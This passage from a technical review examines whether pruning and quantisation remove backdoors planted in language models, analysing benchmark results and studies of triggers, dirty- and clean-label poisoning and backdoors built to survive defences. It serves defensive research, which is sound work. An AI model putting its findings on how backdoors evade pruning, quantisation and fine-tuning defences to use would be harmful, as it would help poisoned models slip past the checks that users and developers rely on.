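Editing the early or middle layers made the backdoor worse, and the model produced the malicious command on 66.7% of clean inputs, up from 8.3%. Fu and Gao suggest that damage to early layers disturbs normal instruction-following, so the model outputs the memorised command instead. A badly chosen layer-wise setting can therefore be worse than no compression.

The advantage of the late layers over the uniform edit is much less certain. The 7-point gap is 17 of 240 responses, which come from only 12 instructions and from one small model with one trigger. The comparison matched the edits by change in weights, not by loss of utility, and did not include a random choice of layers. Fu and Gao also grouped the weights by type. With no limit on the size of the edit, editing only the MLPs gave an ASR of 0% and editing only the attention blocks gave 46.2%. The MLP edit was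 about seven times larger, so this difference does not show that the backdoor is in the MLPs. At equal size, the ASR of the MLP edit rose to 30.4%, which was worse than editing every layer.

A defender with this adapter would not have needed to choose layers. At full strength, the uniform edit reduced the attack success rate to 0%. The edited model answered 38.3% of 300 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 38.7% for the base model without the adapter. Choosing layers could help only if the defender wanted a smaller edit, or if the uniform edit harmed the model too much in ways those questions did not measure.

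Part of the backdoor also remained after the ASR had fallen to 0%. When Fu and Gao fine-tuned the cleaned model on five poisoned examples, the ASR returned to 100% after a single pass, while the base model stayed at 0% after the same treatment. In a separate test, they repeated the deletion six times on both sides of the adapter, removing a new direction each time. This prevented the quick return but also removed two-thirds of the norm of the adapter's B matrix.

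## Uniform pruning and 4-bit quantisation: the BackdoorLLM baselines

In most published tests of compression as a defence against backdoors in language models, researchers prune or quantise the whole model at a single strength, usually as a baseline for another method. A layer-wise setting has to improve on these uniform baselines. The natural reference case is BackdoorLLM, the benchmark that Li and colleagues published at NeurIPS 2025.

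### What the benchmark covers

BackdoorLLM contains more than 200 experiments with eight attacks and models ranging from GPT-2 to Llama-2-70B. Five of the attacks poison the fine-tuning data and differ mainly in the trigger. BadNets, named after an earlier attack on image models, uses a single odd word. VPI uses a phrase that announces a topic, and Sleeper uses a date. MTBA puts one of these three triggers in each input, while CTBA scatters all three through the same input. The other three attacks edit weights, steer activations or tamper with reasoning examples in the prompt.

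The planted behaviours include jailbreaks, targeted refusals with a stock apology, insults, biased text and wrong answers to maths problems.

The defence tests are much narrower. Li and colleagues tried seven defences on one model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, against the five poisoning attacks and two behaviours, targeted refusal and jailbreaking. Two of the defences compress the model, and each was tried at only one strength. For pruning, they used Wanda, calibrated on Wikipedia text, and deleted four weights in every block of eight, so every part of every pruned matrix lost exactly half its weights. For quantisation, they stored the weights as 4-bit integers (INT4).

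BackdoorLLM measured benign utility by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token of ordinary text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

The benchmark also includes CROW (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024), a fine-tuning defence based on the observation that triggers cause abrupt jumps between the internal representations of neighbouring layers. It fine-tunes the model on 100 clean examples while slightly perturbing the inputs, and penalises large changes from one layer to the next.

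### Refusals fell and jailbreaks did not

These are the attack success rates for targeted refusal:

| Attack | No defence | Wanda, 50% | INT4 | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (one word) | 94.5% | 22.0% | 97.9% | 11.7% |
| VPI (topic phrase) | 99.0% | 29.5% | 95.4% | 2.6% |
| Sleeper (date) | 54.9% | 3.5% | 43.2% | 0.0% |
| MTBA (one of three) | 89.9% | 32.5% | 93.2% | 5.9% |
| CTBA (all three) | 82.2% | 48.5% | 77.8% | 3.2% |
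| Average ASR | 84.1% | 27.2% | 81.5% | 4.7% |
| Average perplexity | 7.7 | 11.9 | 7.6 | 7.7 |

Wanda pruning helped against every attack, but it raised perplexity by more than half. INT4 quantisation did not raise perplexity, but it gave almost no protection and slightly raised the attack success rate (ASR) for two attacks. CROW defended better than both without raising perplexity.

On jailbreaks, none of the three worked:

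| Attack | No defence | Wanda, 50% | INT4 | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.9% | 88.9% | 85.9% | 81.8% |
| VPI | 81.8% | 81.8% | 79.8% | 83.6% |
| Sleeper | 82.8% | 80.8% | 81.8% | 89.1% |
| MTBA | 83.8% | 85.9% | 79.8% | 85.1% |
| CTBA | 84.8% | 90.9% | 87.9% | 88.4% |
| Average ASR | 84.2% | 85.7% | 83.0% | 85.6% |
| Average perplexity | 7.4 | 11.3 | 7.4 | 7.4 |

The "no defence" column here comes from the benchmark's main results, because the starting values in its defence table look like a copying error. All five are identical to the benchmark's results for a different behaviour, sentiment misclassification. Their average is higher, at 96.1%, and using them would make every defence appear to help by ten points or more. The compressed models' jailbreak scores correspond to whole numbers out of 99 prompts, so Wanda's largest effect, the rise for CTBA, is six prompts.

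Li and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that refusals are easier to remove because the planted response is always the same sentence, while a jailbreak has to produce a different answer each time. Another possibility is that pruning makes the model refuse less in general, which would lower the ASR for planted refusals and leave jailbreaks as successful as before. The two tables show this pattern. Checking this explanation would require the refusal rate on harmful requests after pruning, but the benchmark reports only ASR and perplexity for its defences. Before any defence, the poisoned models already complied with 27% to 38% of harmful requests that had no trigger, compared with 21% for the original model.

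### The same attacks on more models

Min and colleagues ran the five attacks on three models and used pruning and INT4 quantisation as baselines for CROW. Two of them also worked on BackdoorLLM. They pruned by weight magnitude, ignoring activations, at 35% sparsity for the Llama models and 65% for Mistral. Like the BackdoorLLM baselines, this pruning covered the whole model, whereas the baseline in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* prunes only the fine-tuning update. Min and colleagues also tested a single-word trigger that makes two CodeLlama models insert an unwanted line into Python programs.

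| Model and planted behaviour | No defence | Pruning | INT4 | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insults | 33.2% | 14.6% | 15.8% | 0.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal | 84.1% | 63.4% | 39.5% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, insults | 57.2% | 54.5% | 51.8% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal | 90.1% | 66.6% | 65.5% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-7B, insults | 53.3% | 17.9% | 56.0% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | 85.3% | 58.1% | 83.3% | 1.7% |
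| CodeLlama-7B, inserted code | 63.4% | 33.0% | 33.3% | 0.9% |
| CodeLlama-13B, inserted code | 73.0% | 72.4% | 73.5% | 3.0% |

The averages hide large differences between attacks. In the 13B Llama model, the five backdoors averaged about 66% after either defence. Pruning cut the refusal backdoor with the topic phrase from 90.9% to 1.0%, and INT4 cut it to zero. Both reduced the date backdoor to about 60%, and the other three changed by no more than three points.

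Compression sometimes made a backdoor stronger. Across the 30 combinations of model, attack and behaviour (excluding the code models), pruning raised the ASR in six and INT4 raised it in eight. Most of the increases were small. The largest came from INT4 on Mistral, where the date backdoor's ASR for refusals rose from 58.3% to 94.2%.

The two papers also disagree about INT4. Their ASRs for refusals on Llama-2-7B before any defence match to the second decimal place, so they apparently used the same poisoned models. After INT4, Min and colleagues report an average ASR of 39.5%, and Li and colleagues report 81.5%. Neither paper describes its rounding scheme in any detail. Differences in rounding, or in how they generated and scored the answers, could explain the gap. Either way, knowing only that a defence uses INT4 is not enough to predict its effect.

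### What the pruning cost

Min and colleagues measured utility with MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers another language model scores from 0 to 10. On Mistral, pruning lowered the score of the refusal-backdoored models from 5.2 to 2.8, while INT4 left it at 5.1. Pruning also worked best against insults on Mistral, where it removed 65% of the weights. On the Llama models, where it removed 35%, scores fell by half a point or less and pruning was mostly less effective.

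Perplexity and conversation scores can understate the damage from compression. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) includes pruning and quantisation baselines on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Across four backdoors, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved an average of 49.0% of the problems before compression, 46.4% after quantisation and 2.2% after pruning. When pruning damages a model this much, its ASR is weak evidence of whether the backdoor is gone.

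CROW had an advantage in these comparisons because Min and colleagues set its penalty weight separately for each kind of behaviour (5.5 for insults and inserted code, 11 for refusals), but used the same pruning level for every behaviour within a model family. CROW's lead on refusals and insults is probably too wide for tuning to explain, but these tests don't show the best that uniform pruning can do.

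### Triggers in the model's own answers

In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors triggered by a word in the model's own earlier reply instead of in the user's message. If the model has used the word, it complies with a harmful request later in the same conversation. Filters that inspect only the user's messages cannot detect this trigger, so changing the weights looks like the more promising defence.

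INT4 quantisation made little difference. On Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, the attack success rate was 100% before and after quantisation at all three poisoning rates. On Llama-2-7B, it fell from 93.8% to 88.3% at the lowest poisoning rate and did not fall noticeably at the other two. DeepSeek-R1 was a partial exception, where it fell from 83.8% to 75.0%, from 95.8% to 73.7% and from 88.5% to 83.9%.

These figures count only conversations in which the trigger word had appeared, and quantisation changed how often it did. In one Mistral model the share dropped from 41% to 10%, so its perfect score after quantisation is based on few cases. In Gemma the share rose at every poisoning rate. The study reports no utility scores for the quantised models. It also identified compliance by a rule instead of by judging content, and compression can distort such counts.

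### A backdoor designed to persist

In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested a jailbreak backdoor designed to survive later defences, along with several older backdoors. Only two of their seven defences, Wanda and INT4, compress the model. Three others retrain it (including CROW), one tries to detect triggered inputs, and one changes how the model samples its words. They measured ASR on 208 harmful requests, using a separate language model to judge whether each answer contained real harmful detail. Their standard pruning level was 20%, chosen to limit the loss of ability.

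| Model and backdoor | No defence | Wanda, 20% | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, conventional | 95.2% | 74.0% | 97.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, long trigger | 97.1% | 85.6% | 96.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, persistent | 98.6% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, conventional | 99.0% | 21.6% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, long trigger | 98.6% | 6.2% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, persistent | 95.2% | 89.9% | 95.9% |

The same pruning level nearly removed the long-trigger backdoor from Qwen but barely weakened it in Llama, and the persistent backdoor survived in both models. CROW did no better against the persistent backdoor. On Llama, it cut the conventional backdoor's success rate to 7.2% but left the persistent one's at 96.6%. The older backdoors hardly worked on a third model, Gemma4-12B, even before any defence, so their low scores there after compression are not evidence that compression works.

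Wanda's clearest success was on Mistral-7B, where it reduced the success rate of Sleeper Agents, a publicly released backdoor, from 93.2% to 0%. It probably did not do so by breaking the model, because the persistent backdoor, planted in the same base model, still worked 91.8% of the time after Wanda pruning.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues then pruned the persistent Llama model more heavily. They measured ability with MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and counted how often the model answered harmful requests that did not contain the trigger.

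| Weights removed by Wanda | ASR | Harmful requests answered without trigger | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.6% | 1.4% | 47.2% |
| 20% | 100.0% | 2.4% | 41.4% |
| 30% | 98.1% | 1.9% | 38.3% |
| 40% | 60.6% | 2.4% | 33.7% |
| 50% | 0.9% | 3.9% | 21.8% |

The model's ability declined from the first pruning step, but the backdoor held until ability had fallen by nearly nine points, after which the backdoor collapsed. Li and colleagues also pruned half the weights. At that level, the model in this study had lost more than half its MMLU-Pro score, so it may have failed to write detailed harmful answers because it could no longer write detailed answers. It still refused 96% of harmful requests without the trigger, which is evidence against the idea that pruning broadly weakens refusals, at least in this model. The study did not measure false refusals.

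### Why one setting for every layer can fail

Wanda scores weights by their size and the strength of their inputs on ordinary text, then removes the lowest-scoring ones. This eliminates a backdoor only if the weights that the backdoor needs score low. If the backdoor shares heads and neurons with ordinary processing, pruning eliminates it only after damaging the rest of the model. The table above fits this explanation but doesn't test it. Lasnier and colleagues found such sharing for language-switching triggers, but it remains a conjecture for the backdoors in BackdoorLLM. It may not hold for all of them, since *ToxScreen* found that backdoors which suppress refusals can fail before general ability declines. One test would be to calibrate Wanda on text that contains the trigger and see whether the backdoor then survives more pruning.

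A backdoor could also survive because fine-tuning spreads it thinly over many weights. Suppose pruning removes a fraction of the planted signal equal to the sparsity. In the earlier toy example, the trigger produced an output of 0.4 and the backdoor needed more than 0.3. Removing 20% of the signal leaves 0.32, so the backdoor still works, but removing 30% leaves 0.28, so it fails. This would produce the sudden collapse in the table, but it is only an illustration and ignores the disturbance from deleting the ordinary part of each weight.

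Fine-tuning may change each weight by far less than one 4-bit step, but the combined effect of these changes can survive rounding. Consider a neuron with 4,096 inputs, each equal to 1, and suppose that fine-tuning raised every weight by 1% of a step. Most weights still round to the same value as before, but about 1% of them, or 41, were just below a rounding boundary and now round one step higher. The neuron's output therefore rises by about 41 steps, the same as without rounding (4,096 × 0.01). The rounding errors point in random directions and largely cancel, leaving a typical total error of about 18 steps, less than half the planted change.

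The arithmetic assumes that all the changes push the output the same way when the trigger is present. Rounding would more easily remove a less coordinated backdoor, which might be why INT4 weakened some backdoors and not others. There is good evidence that backdoors can survive rounding. *Quantization Blindspots* (2025) also found this in image classifiers, where the ASR stayed above 99% at 8 bits and above 90% at 4 bits, even on a dataset where 4-bit rounding severely reduced accuracy. But the paper did not compare the size of the rounding error with the size of the trigger's effect, so it doesn't test whether the arithmetic explains why the backdoors survived.

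Zhang, Guan and colleagues estimated the direction in Llama-2-7B's activations that corresponds to refusing, then measured how far the activations extended in that direction with and without the trigger word in the conversation. The trigger lowered the average from 71.0 to 67.9 in the last layer, and it lowered the value in 95 of 100 matched pairs. Repeating this measurement on the quantised model would show whether 4-bit rounding disturbs the refusal signal more or less than the trigger does.

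## Five pruning methods on about 800 backdoored models: ToxScreen

Whether pruning can remove a backdoor without much loss of ordinary ability depends partly on how much of the network the backdoor occupies. Pruning should damage both at about the same rate if the backdoor is spread as widely as ordinary ability, but the right kind of pruning could remove the backdoor early if it is confined to a small part of the network. *ToxScreen*, a benchmark from July 2026, tested this by planting backdoors in about 800 models and applying five pruning methods to them.

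### Six models and four planted behaviours

The models are fine-tuned versions of six open chat models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-4B, OLMo-3-7B and Gemma-3-12B. The last number in each name is the size in billions of parameters.

The developers planted four behaviours. Refusal suppression makes the model answer harmful requests. Sentiment steering makes its answers to ordinary questions gloomy. Misclassification causes a safety classifier to label unsafe text as safe. Entity steering makes the model speak badly of Elon Musk whenever he comes up, so the trigger is the topic itself. The other three behaviours use triggers such as the word "pls", the name of a US politician, or a request rewritten in Gen-Z slang.

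For every configuration, the developers also trained a clean control on the same ordinary examples, without the poisoned ones. Across four ability tests, the backdoored models' average accuracy stayed within about 2.5% of their controls', so planting a backdoor had little effect on accuracy beyond that of fine-tuning itself.

Not all of the backdoors worked. This table shows the ASR of the strongest backdoor for each behaviour and model. The figure in brackets is how often the same model showed the behaviour without the trigger.

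| Planted behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression | 38% (11%) | 22% (13%) | 64% (1%) | 82% (23%) | 79% (45%) | 40% (0%) |
| Misclassification | 100% (13%) | 100% (1%) | 100% (14%) | 15% (1%) | 70% (0%) | 96% (8%) |
| Sentiment steering | 83% (2%) | 85% (1%) | 5% (2%) | 71% (1%) | 75% (3%) | 8% (1%) |
| Entity steering | 95% (0%) | 63% (0%) | 92% (3%) | 97% (0%) | 55% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

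Sentiment steering essentially failed in the 7B and 70B models, and refusal suppression was weak in the two smallest.

### The hypothesis and the five methods

The developers reasoned that a model learns its general abilities from a wide variety of text and stores them redundantly, so it can lose many components and still reach the right answer. They expected a backdoor, which comes from a short, narrow round of fine-tuning, to occupy a smaller circuit. Pruning the right part of the network should therefore destroy the backdoor before it destroys general ability. This idea is related to the dormant-neuron hypothesis, which holds that the backdoored part of a network is inactive on clean text, but it concerns how much of the network the backdoor occupies.

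They tried five ways of pruning:

- removing whole attention heads
- removing whole MLP layers
- global magnitude pruning, across the whole model
- layer-wise magnitude pruning, within each layer
- random pruning, which deletes individual weights by chance

ToxScreen ran each method at 0%, 10%, 50% and 90% sparsity and measured ability with MMLU. For refusal suppression, it measured ASR with HarmBench, a set of harmful requests with a classifier that judges whether an answer does what the request asked.

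At the same sparsity, different pruning methods delete different shares of the weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention matrices hold about 19% of each layer's weights and the MLP holds the other 81%. At 50% sparsity, removing half the heads therefore deletes roughly 10% of the weights in the layers, and removing half the MLP layers deletes about 40%. Unstructured pruning, which removes individual weights anywhere in the layers, deletes the full 50%.

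### Refusal suppression weakened and sentiment steering persisted

For refusal suppression, the average ASR before pruning was about 21%. Removing half the attention heads lowered it to about 10%, and removing half the MLP layers lowered it to about 7%. In both cases, MMLU accuracy fell to between 0.43 and 0.45, about three-quarters of its original level. Full-model unstructured pruning at 50% lowered the ASR further, to about 2%, but MMLU accuracy fell to about 0.30. ToxScreen concludes that the hypothesis holds for refusal suppression when pruning removes whole components.

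ToxScreen concluded that pruning fails against sentiment steering. Removing half of the heads or MLP layers reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 46% to about 26%, while MMLU fell from 0.58 to about 0.44. At 90% sparsity, the ASR rose to between 61% and 81%, even though MMLU had fallen to 0.24.

### The cost measured against chance

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guesses scores about 0.25. A fall from 0.58 to 0.44 sounds like the loss of a quarter of the model's ability, but a score of 0.58 is only 0.33 above guessing, and a score of 0.44 is 0.19 above it. The share that survives is

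(0.44 − 0.25) / (0.58 − 0.25) ≈ 58%.

By the same calculation, a score of 0.30 corresponds to about 15% kept, and a score of 0.24 to none. The next table shows all the published results with this correction, using 0.58 as the starting score for both behaviours. The shares are approximate because the published figures are rounded.

| Behaviour and pruning | ASR before and after | Share of ASR left | MMLU after | Share of ability above chance left |
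|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal suppression, 50% of heads | 21% → 10% | 48% | 0.43–0.45 | 55–61% |
| Refusal suppression, 50% of MLP layers | 21% → 7% | 33% | 0.43–0.45 | 55–61% |
| Refusal suppression, 50% unstructured | 21% → 2% | 10% | 0.30 | 15% |
| Sentiment steering, 50% of heads or MLP layers | 46% → 26% | 57% | 0.44 | 58% |
| Sentiment steering, 90% | 46% → 61–81% | over 100% | 0.24 | none |

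The contrast between sentiment steering and refusal suppression now looks smaller. Pruning whole components reduced the model's ability equally for both, so the different verdicts come entirely from the attack success rate (ASR). For sentiment steering, the backdoor and the model's ability declined at the same rate. For refusal suppression, pruning heads or individual weights weakened the backdoor only slightly faster than it reduced ability. Only removing MLP layers clearly weakened the backdoor first.

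Even there, bringing the ASR down to 7% removes more than 40% of the model's measurable ability. Lighter pruning might offer a better trade-off, but the paper gives no figures for 10% sparsity.

### A broken model scores differently on the two tests

The two ASRs also respond differently when pruning damages the model. An answer counts as a success on HarmBench only if it carries out the harmful request, so some of the fall in refusal-suppression ASR could come from lost writing ability, which MMLU may not detect.

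Sentiment steering is much easier for the model, which only has to sound negative. *ToxScreen* uses another language model to judge, yes or no, whether each response shows strong negative sentiment, with no option for incoherent text. At 90% sparsity the models scored at about chance on MMLU, so the rise to 61–81% may mean that the judge misclassified garbled output as negative.

Alternatively, the planted behaviour may really have become more common. When Fu and Gao edited the early or middle layers of their small model, it produced the malicious command on most clean inputs. Pruning the clean controls and giving their answers to the same judge would help separate the two explanations. If the controls also scored above 60%, the judge would be responding to the damage from pruning. The developers report pruning only the backdoored models.

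### What the averages conceal

The starting ASR for refusal suppression is only 21% because it averages over many backdoors that barely worked. The strongest refusal backdoors in the six models average 54%. A fall from 21% to 10% could mean that pruning made every backdoor half as effective, or that it eliminated half of the working backdoors and left the others intact. The difference matters to a defender, who has only one model to clean.

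Much of the 21% may also be unrelated to the trigger. The models with the strongest refusal backdoors answered an average of about 16% of harmful requests without it. These models may be more compliant than the rest, so 16% is only a rough estimate for the others. If it is close, the trigger added about five points to the average, and pruning reduced the ASR below the rate at which the models answered harmful requests without the trigger, so it must have reduced harmful answers in general.

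ToxScreen's developers also attached random words to harmful requests sent to Llama-3.1-8B models with a refusal backdoor. The median ASR was 53%, although none of the words was the trigger. In a forum post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues write that simple backdoor training often damages models so badly that nobody would deploy them, and that their backdoored models were much easier to jailbreak by ordinary means.

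The sentiment backdoors are a cleaner test in this respect, since the models almost never showed the behaviour without the trigger. However, their average success rate of 46% includes the 7B and 70B models, where even the best backdoor succeeded only 5% and 8% of the time. Entity steering would have been a better test than either, because its strongest backdoors succeeded at least 55% of the time in all six models and the behaviour almost never appeared without the trigger. The paper does not report how pruning affected entity steering or misclassification.

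### Is refusal suppression the more localised backdoor?

A separate experiment in *ToxScreen* complicates the paper's conclusion that refusal suppression occupies a sparser circuit. Some backdoors were trained with an extra penalty whenever the model's outputs, or its activations in the first half of the layers, differed from the original model's on clean inputs. A backdoor that can be kept separate from normal processing should survive this penalty.

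Sentiment steering mostly took hold in models trained with the penalty, with an average attack success rate (ASR) of about 68%, excluding Llama-3.1-8B, which the training broke. Refusal suppression mostly failed to take hold, with an average ASR of about 9%, compared with 39% for matched models trained without the penalty. Two of the eight refusal runs used the broken 8B model, but they can explain only a small part of this difference. The developers suggest that the penalty conflicts with the internal change needed to disable refusal.

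On this evidence, sentiment steering is the easier behaviour to separate from normal processing, but the pruning results suggested the opposite. Both findings can be true, because a backdoor may be spread over many weights and still have no effect on clean inputs. Such a backdoor would be hard to remove by pruning weights by size or at random, but might be easier to remove with a method that looks for activity on triggered text.

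Searches that target the backdoor directly have found much smaller circuits than *ToxScreen*'s pruning results suggest. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a method for finding the parts of a model that carry out a given behaviour. For a jailbreak backdoor with the trigger "cf", it found a circuit of 1.7% of the parameters in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 3.2% in Qwen3-8B. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* describes a method that ranks attention heads by their contribution to a backdoor. Removing about 3% of the heads cut the ASR by more than 90%.

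In *ToxScreen*, removing half the heads only halved the ASR, probably because of how the heads were chosen. If only 3% of heads matter and a pruning rule ignores the trigger, each important head has about an even chance of surviving when half of all heads are removed. This result is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is spread across many heads. But a defender can't rank heads by their contribution to a backdoor without some way to activate it.

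How an attacker plants the backdoor also matters. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of poisoning training data. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to an example and changes its answer to the one they want. In a clean-label attack, they add the trigger only to examples that already have that answer, so every poisoned example looks correct.

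They planted dirty-label and clean-label backdoors in Gemma-2-9B, using a news-classification task, and used a sparse autoencoder to find the 60 features that contributed most to each backdoor. In the dirty-label models, 27 to 35 of these features were active mainly when the poisoned model's input contained the trigger. In the clean-label models, only 10 to 16 were, and 23 to 26 also had ordinary functions on clean text. The difference also affected defences. On Llama-3.1-8B, CROW, which had removed most planted refusals in the BackdoorLLM tests, cut the average ASR of dirty-label backdoors to about 16% but left that of clean-label ones at around 90%.

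*ToxScreen*'s refusal and sentiment backdoors both pair the trigger with a changed answer, so this distinction doesn't explain why they responded differently to pruning. It does suggest that clean-label backdoors would be harder to prune than either, since they share more features with the model's ordinary abilities.

### The missing comparison between global and layer-wise pruning

The names of the two magnitude methods are easy to misread. Layer-wise magnitude pruning normally removes the same fraction of weights from every layer, so its setting is uniform. Global magnitude pruning normally ranks all the model's weights together, so layers with small weights lose a larger fraction. It therefore produces a layer-wise setting, though the defender doesn't choose how the layers differ.

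For example, suppose one layer has weights of size 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another has weights of size 3, 4, 5 and 6. At 50% sparsity, the layer-wise method removes two weights from each. The global method removes the four smallest overall (1, 2, 3 and 3), so the first layer loses three weights and the second loses one. If a backdoor depends on the second layer, the global method is more likely to leave it intact.

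*ToxScreen* doesn't show whether this difference matters on real backdoors. Its developers say they measured all five methods at every sparsity, but the paper gives separate results only for heads and MLP layers. The 2% ASR and 0.30 MMLU are reported for "full-model unstructured pruning", which could mean the global method, the layer-wise method, random pruning or an average of them. The forum post by Hughes and colleagues contains no pruning results.

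The equally important results for random pruning are also missing. In Fu and Gao's experiment, removing two channels at random eliminated most of the backdoor. If random pruning also reduced refusal suppression to about 2%, choosing weights by size would have contributed nothing.

The developers say they have released the models and evaluation code, so other researchers could fill these gaps. A good first experiment would compare global, layer-wise and random pruning on the entity-steering models at the same drop in MMLU score, and prune the clean controls in the same way.

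## Pruning more attention heads in deeper layers: experiments on BERT

*ToxScreen* left open whether pruning some layers harder than others helps against a real backdoor. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, by Santosh Chapagain, Shah Muhammad Hamdi and Soukaina Filali Boubrahimi, tests this more directly. It compares six ways of pruning attention heads, one of which removes a larger share of the heads in deeper layers. Despite the title, the experiments use BERT, an older and much smaller model that Google released in 2018. BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and here it labels texts instead of writing them.

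The victim downloads an already backdoored BERT and fine-tunes it on clean data, here to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 dataset). Because fine-tuning is part of normal use, pruning has to improve on fine-tuning alone. The attacker plants the backdoor using the victim's own dataset. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, call this "full data knowledge" and use it to estimate how strong such attacks can get.

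### Label flip rate

Chapagain and colleagues measure the attack by the label flip rate (LFR), which Kurita and colleagues introduced:

LFR = triggered negative reviews that the model labels positive / all triggered negative reviews.

The label flip rate (LFR) is the attack success rate (ASR) of a backdoor that makes the model output the label "positive". It is above zero even without a backdoor, because a clean model also labels some negative reviews positive. Kurita and colleagues measured an LFR of 4.2% for a clean BERT when the trigger was a rare word.

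The baseline can be much higher when the trigger is a sentence structure or style, as in two attacks that Chapagain and colleagues used. HiddenKiller paraphrases each sentence into an uncommon grammatical pattern that opens with a subordinate clause, and StyleBkd rewrites it in a style such as the Bible's. This rewriting can change a review's meaning. In *BITE* (2022), which describes another attack on text classifiers, human raters gave syntactically rewritten reviews a label-consistency score of 0.62 and style-rewritten ones 0.80. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022), Shen, Jiang and colleagues found that a BERT trained only on clean data had an LFR of 25.5% on the syntactic trigger. They recommend subtracting the clean model's rate from the poisoned model's.

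### PURE: removing heads that are quiet on clean text

Several of the six methods build on PURE, a defence that Zhao, Xu and Yuan (2024) describe in *Defense against Backdoor Attack on Pre-trained Language Models*. BERT places a special summary token at the start of every text, and the classifier uses that token's final representation. In a poisoned BERT, a trigger word can draw the attention that the summary token would normally spread over the text. When Zhao and colleagues planted a backdoor with trigger words such as "bb", the trigger received over 90% of the summary token's attention in five of the last layer's 12 heads.

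A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't observe this, so Zhao and colleagues looked for a sign of it on clean text. They scored each head by the variance of its attention,

Var = Σⱼ (aⱼ − 1/n)² / (n − 1),

where aⱼ is the share of the summary token's attention that goes to token j, and n is the number of tokens. The variance is 0 if the head attends to all tokens equally and 1/n if it attends to only one. For texts of 256 tokens the maximum is about 0.0039. One of the five captured heads scored above 0.0035 on triggered reviews and below 0.0005 on clean ones. This is the dormant-neuron idea applied to heads.

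PURE fine-tunes the poisoned model on clean data, then removes the lowest-variance heads one at a time until accuracy on clean validation data drops below 85%. It then returns to the original poisoned model, removes the same heads, and fine-tunes it with a penalty that discourages the summary token from concentrating on a few tokens. A rare-word backdoor still had an LFR of 100% after plain fine-tuning, and PURE reduced this to 14.6%. The penalty accounted for most of this reduction, since it brought the LFR down to 14.3% without any pruning, while pruning without the penalty left it at 46.5%, with large differences between runs.

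The penalty varies by layer and is heavier where the remaining heads have low variance. Without pruning, Zhao and colleagues compared it with a uniform penalty on every layer at five strengths. The layer-specific penalty suppressed the backdoors about as well and kept clean accuracy higher. However, its weights range from 0 to 1 while the uniform weights were all 1, so the uniform version always applied a larger total penalty, which may explain some of its lost accuracy.

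### Six ways to choose the heads

The gradient-based method of Chapagain and colleagues works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the poisoned model on clean training data.
2. Score every head by how strongly the training loss responds to changes in its key matrix W, using the sum over batches of ‖∂L/∂W‖.
3. Rank all the heads together and remove a few with the lowest scores.
4. Check accuracy on clean validation data, and repeat step 3 until it falls below 85%.
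5. Backtrack by restoring the most important heads from the last round.
6. Reload the downloaded model, remove the chosen heads, and fine-tune it on the clean data.

The copy from step 1 serves only to choose the heads.

The layer-wise method removes a preset share of the heads in each layer, rising from 20% in the early layers to 80% in the deepest, on the assumption that deeper layers are more susceptible to backdoors. Within each layer it removes the heads with the lowest variance and always leaves at least one. If the share rises evenly with depth, the method removes about two heads from the first layer, nine or ten from the last, and half of the model's heads overall.

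The other four methods are variations on these. One adds a penalty on weight size to the gradient-based method. A randomised method deletes heads at random several times and combines the resulting models. The reinforcement-learning method usually removes the lowest-variance head in the whole model but sometimes picks one at random. Bayesian pruning runs the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and removes the heads with the lowest uncertainty.

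### The results

The table also includes three baselines without pruning: plain fine-tuning, fine-tuning at a higher learning rate (larger steps during training), and maximum-entropy fine-tuning, which first trains the model to be uncertain about every label. The ± figures show the spread between runs.

| Method | LFR, syntactic trigger | Clean accuracy | LFR, style trigger | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
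| Plain fine-tuning | 41.73 ± 3.97% | 91.94% | 35.37 ± 2.05% | 92.26% |
| Higher learning rate | 33.35 ± 1.86% | 91.53% | 28.22 ± 3.82% | 91.29% |
| Maximum entropy | 49.16 ± 3.10% | 91.42% | 29.77 ± 5.59% | 91.69% |
| PURE | 34.53 ± 0.91% | 91.55% | 29.53 ± 2.16% | 91.67% |
| Gradient-based | 31.71 ± 0.85% | 91.61% | 30.29 ± 1.36% | 91.32% |
| Gradient-based with weight penalty | 33.62 ± 1.90% | 92.69% | 31.56 ± 2.85% | 90.96% |
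| Layer-wise, 20% to 80% | 37.35 ± 0.78% | 92.55% | 33.01 ± 2.39% | 92.53% |
| Randomised | 37.54 ± 2.50% | 92.42% | 32.31 ± 4.34% | 92.60% |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.54 ± 1.99% | 92.70% | 28.11 ± 1.52% | 92.83% |
| Bayesian | 37.37 ± 1.37% | 92.61% | 29.52 ± 1.25% | 92.59% |

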